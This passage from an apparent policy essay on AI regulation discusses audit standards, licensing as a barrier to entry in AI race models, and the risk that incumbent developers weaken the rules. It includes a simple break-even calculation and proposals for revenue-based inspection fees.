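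Schruers raised the more basic problem that legislators must first decide what an AI audit measures. He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Without an agreed standard, even an honest auditor can confirm only that a developer follows its own safety plan, so a developer can pass by writing an undemanding plan. But if the largest companies write the standard at their regular meetings under the accord, they may choose tests they already pass.

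### Fewer racers and stronger incumbents

A barrier to entry might make AI safer by reducing the number of competitors. In several of the race models, including Gan's, companies with fewer competitors are under less pressure to rush, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest limiting the number on purpose. An expensive licence would do that even if it had no other effect. The remaining companies would also have more profit to protect, which would make them more careful according to Klein and Leffler's theory.

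However, a smaller group could more easily organise to weaken the rule afterwards. A government that relies on three suppliers for its own AI will also hesitate to shut one down.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent with open entry. A licensing law reduces it to 8 percent by driving out some competitors and requiring precautions. If the remaining companies later get the precautions removed, the chance rises to 14 percent, because no rival or regulator is left to check them. The law makes people safer on average only if the chance of that happening is below one in three. In general, if the law cuts the risk by G while it holds and leaves it L higher than before if the companies weaken it, the break-even probability is

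G/(G + L)

In the race models, G appears to be small if it comes only from having fewer developers. Going from five developers to three reduces the risk only a little in Gan's scenario and slightly increases it in Polborn's model. In Gan's model, a rule that slows every developer reduces the risk far more, without removing any. Excluding rivals is therefore a poor reason to support an expensive rule, even for someone who worries mainly about racing.

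Legislators can also reduce L. If the standards are public, a newcomer can prepare for them and outsiders can see when somebody weakens them. An expiry date forces Congress to look at the rule again, but it can also make the rule easier to end. Under the June draft, the audits would have expired after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, and companies would only have needed to block a renewal to end the audits.

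How a law charges for inspections affects both the barrier to small developers and the auditors' independence. Unlike a fixed fee, a charge of 0.1 percent of revenue would take $80 million a year from a developer with revenue of $80 billion and $10,000 from one with $10 million. If the money went into a common fund like Gujarat's, small developers could afford independent inspections too. The law would have to fix the rate and make payment compulsory, because the largest developers would still supply most of the fund's budget and could otherwise threaten to withhold the money when they disliked a report.
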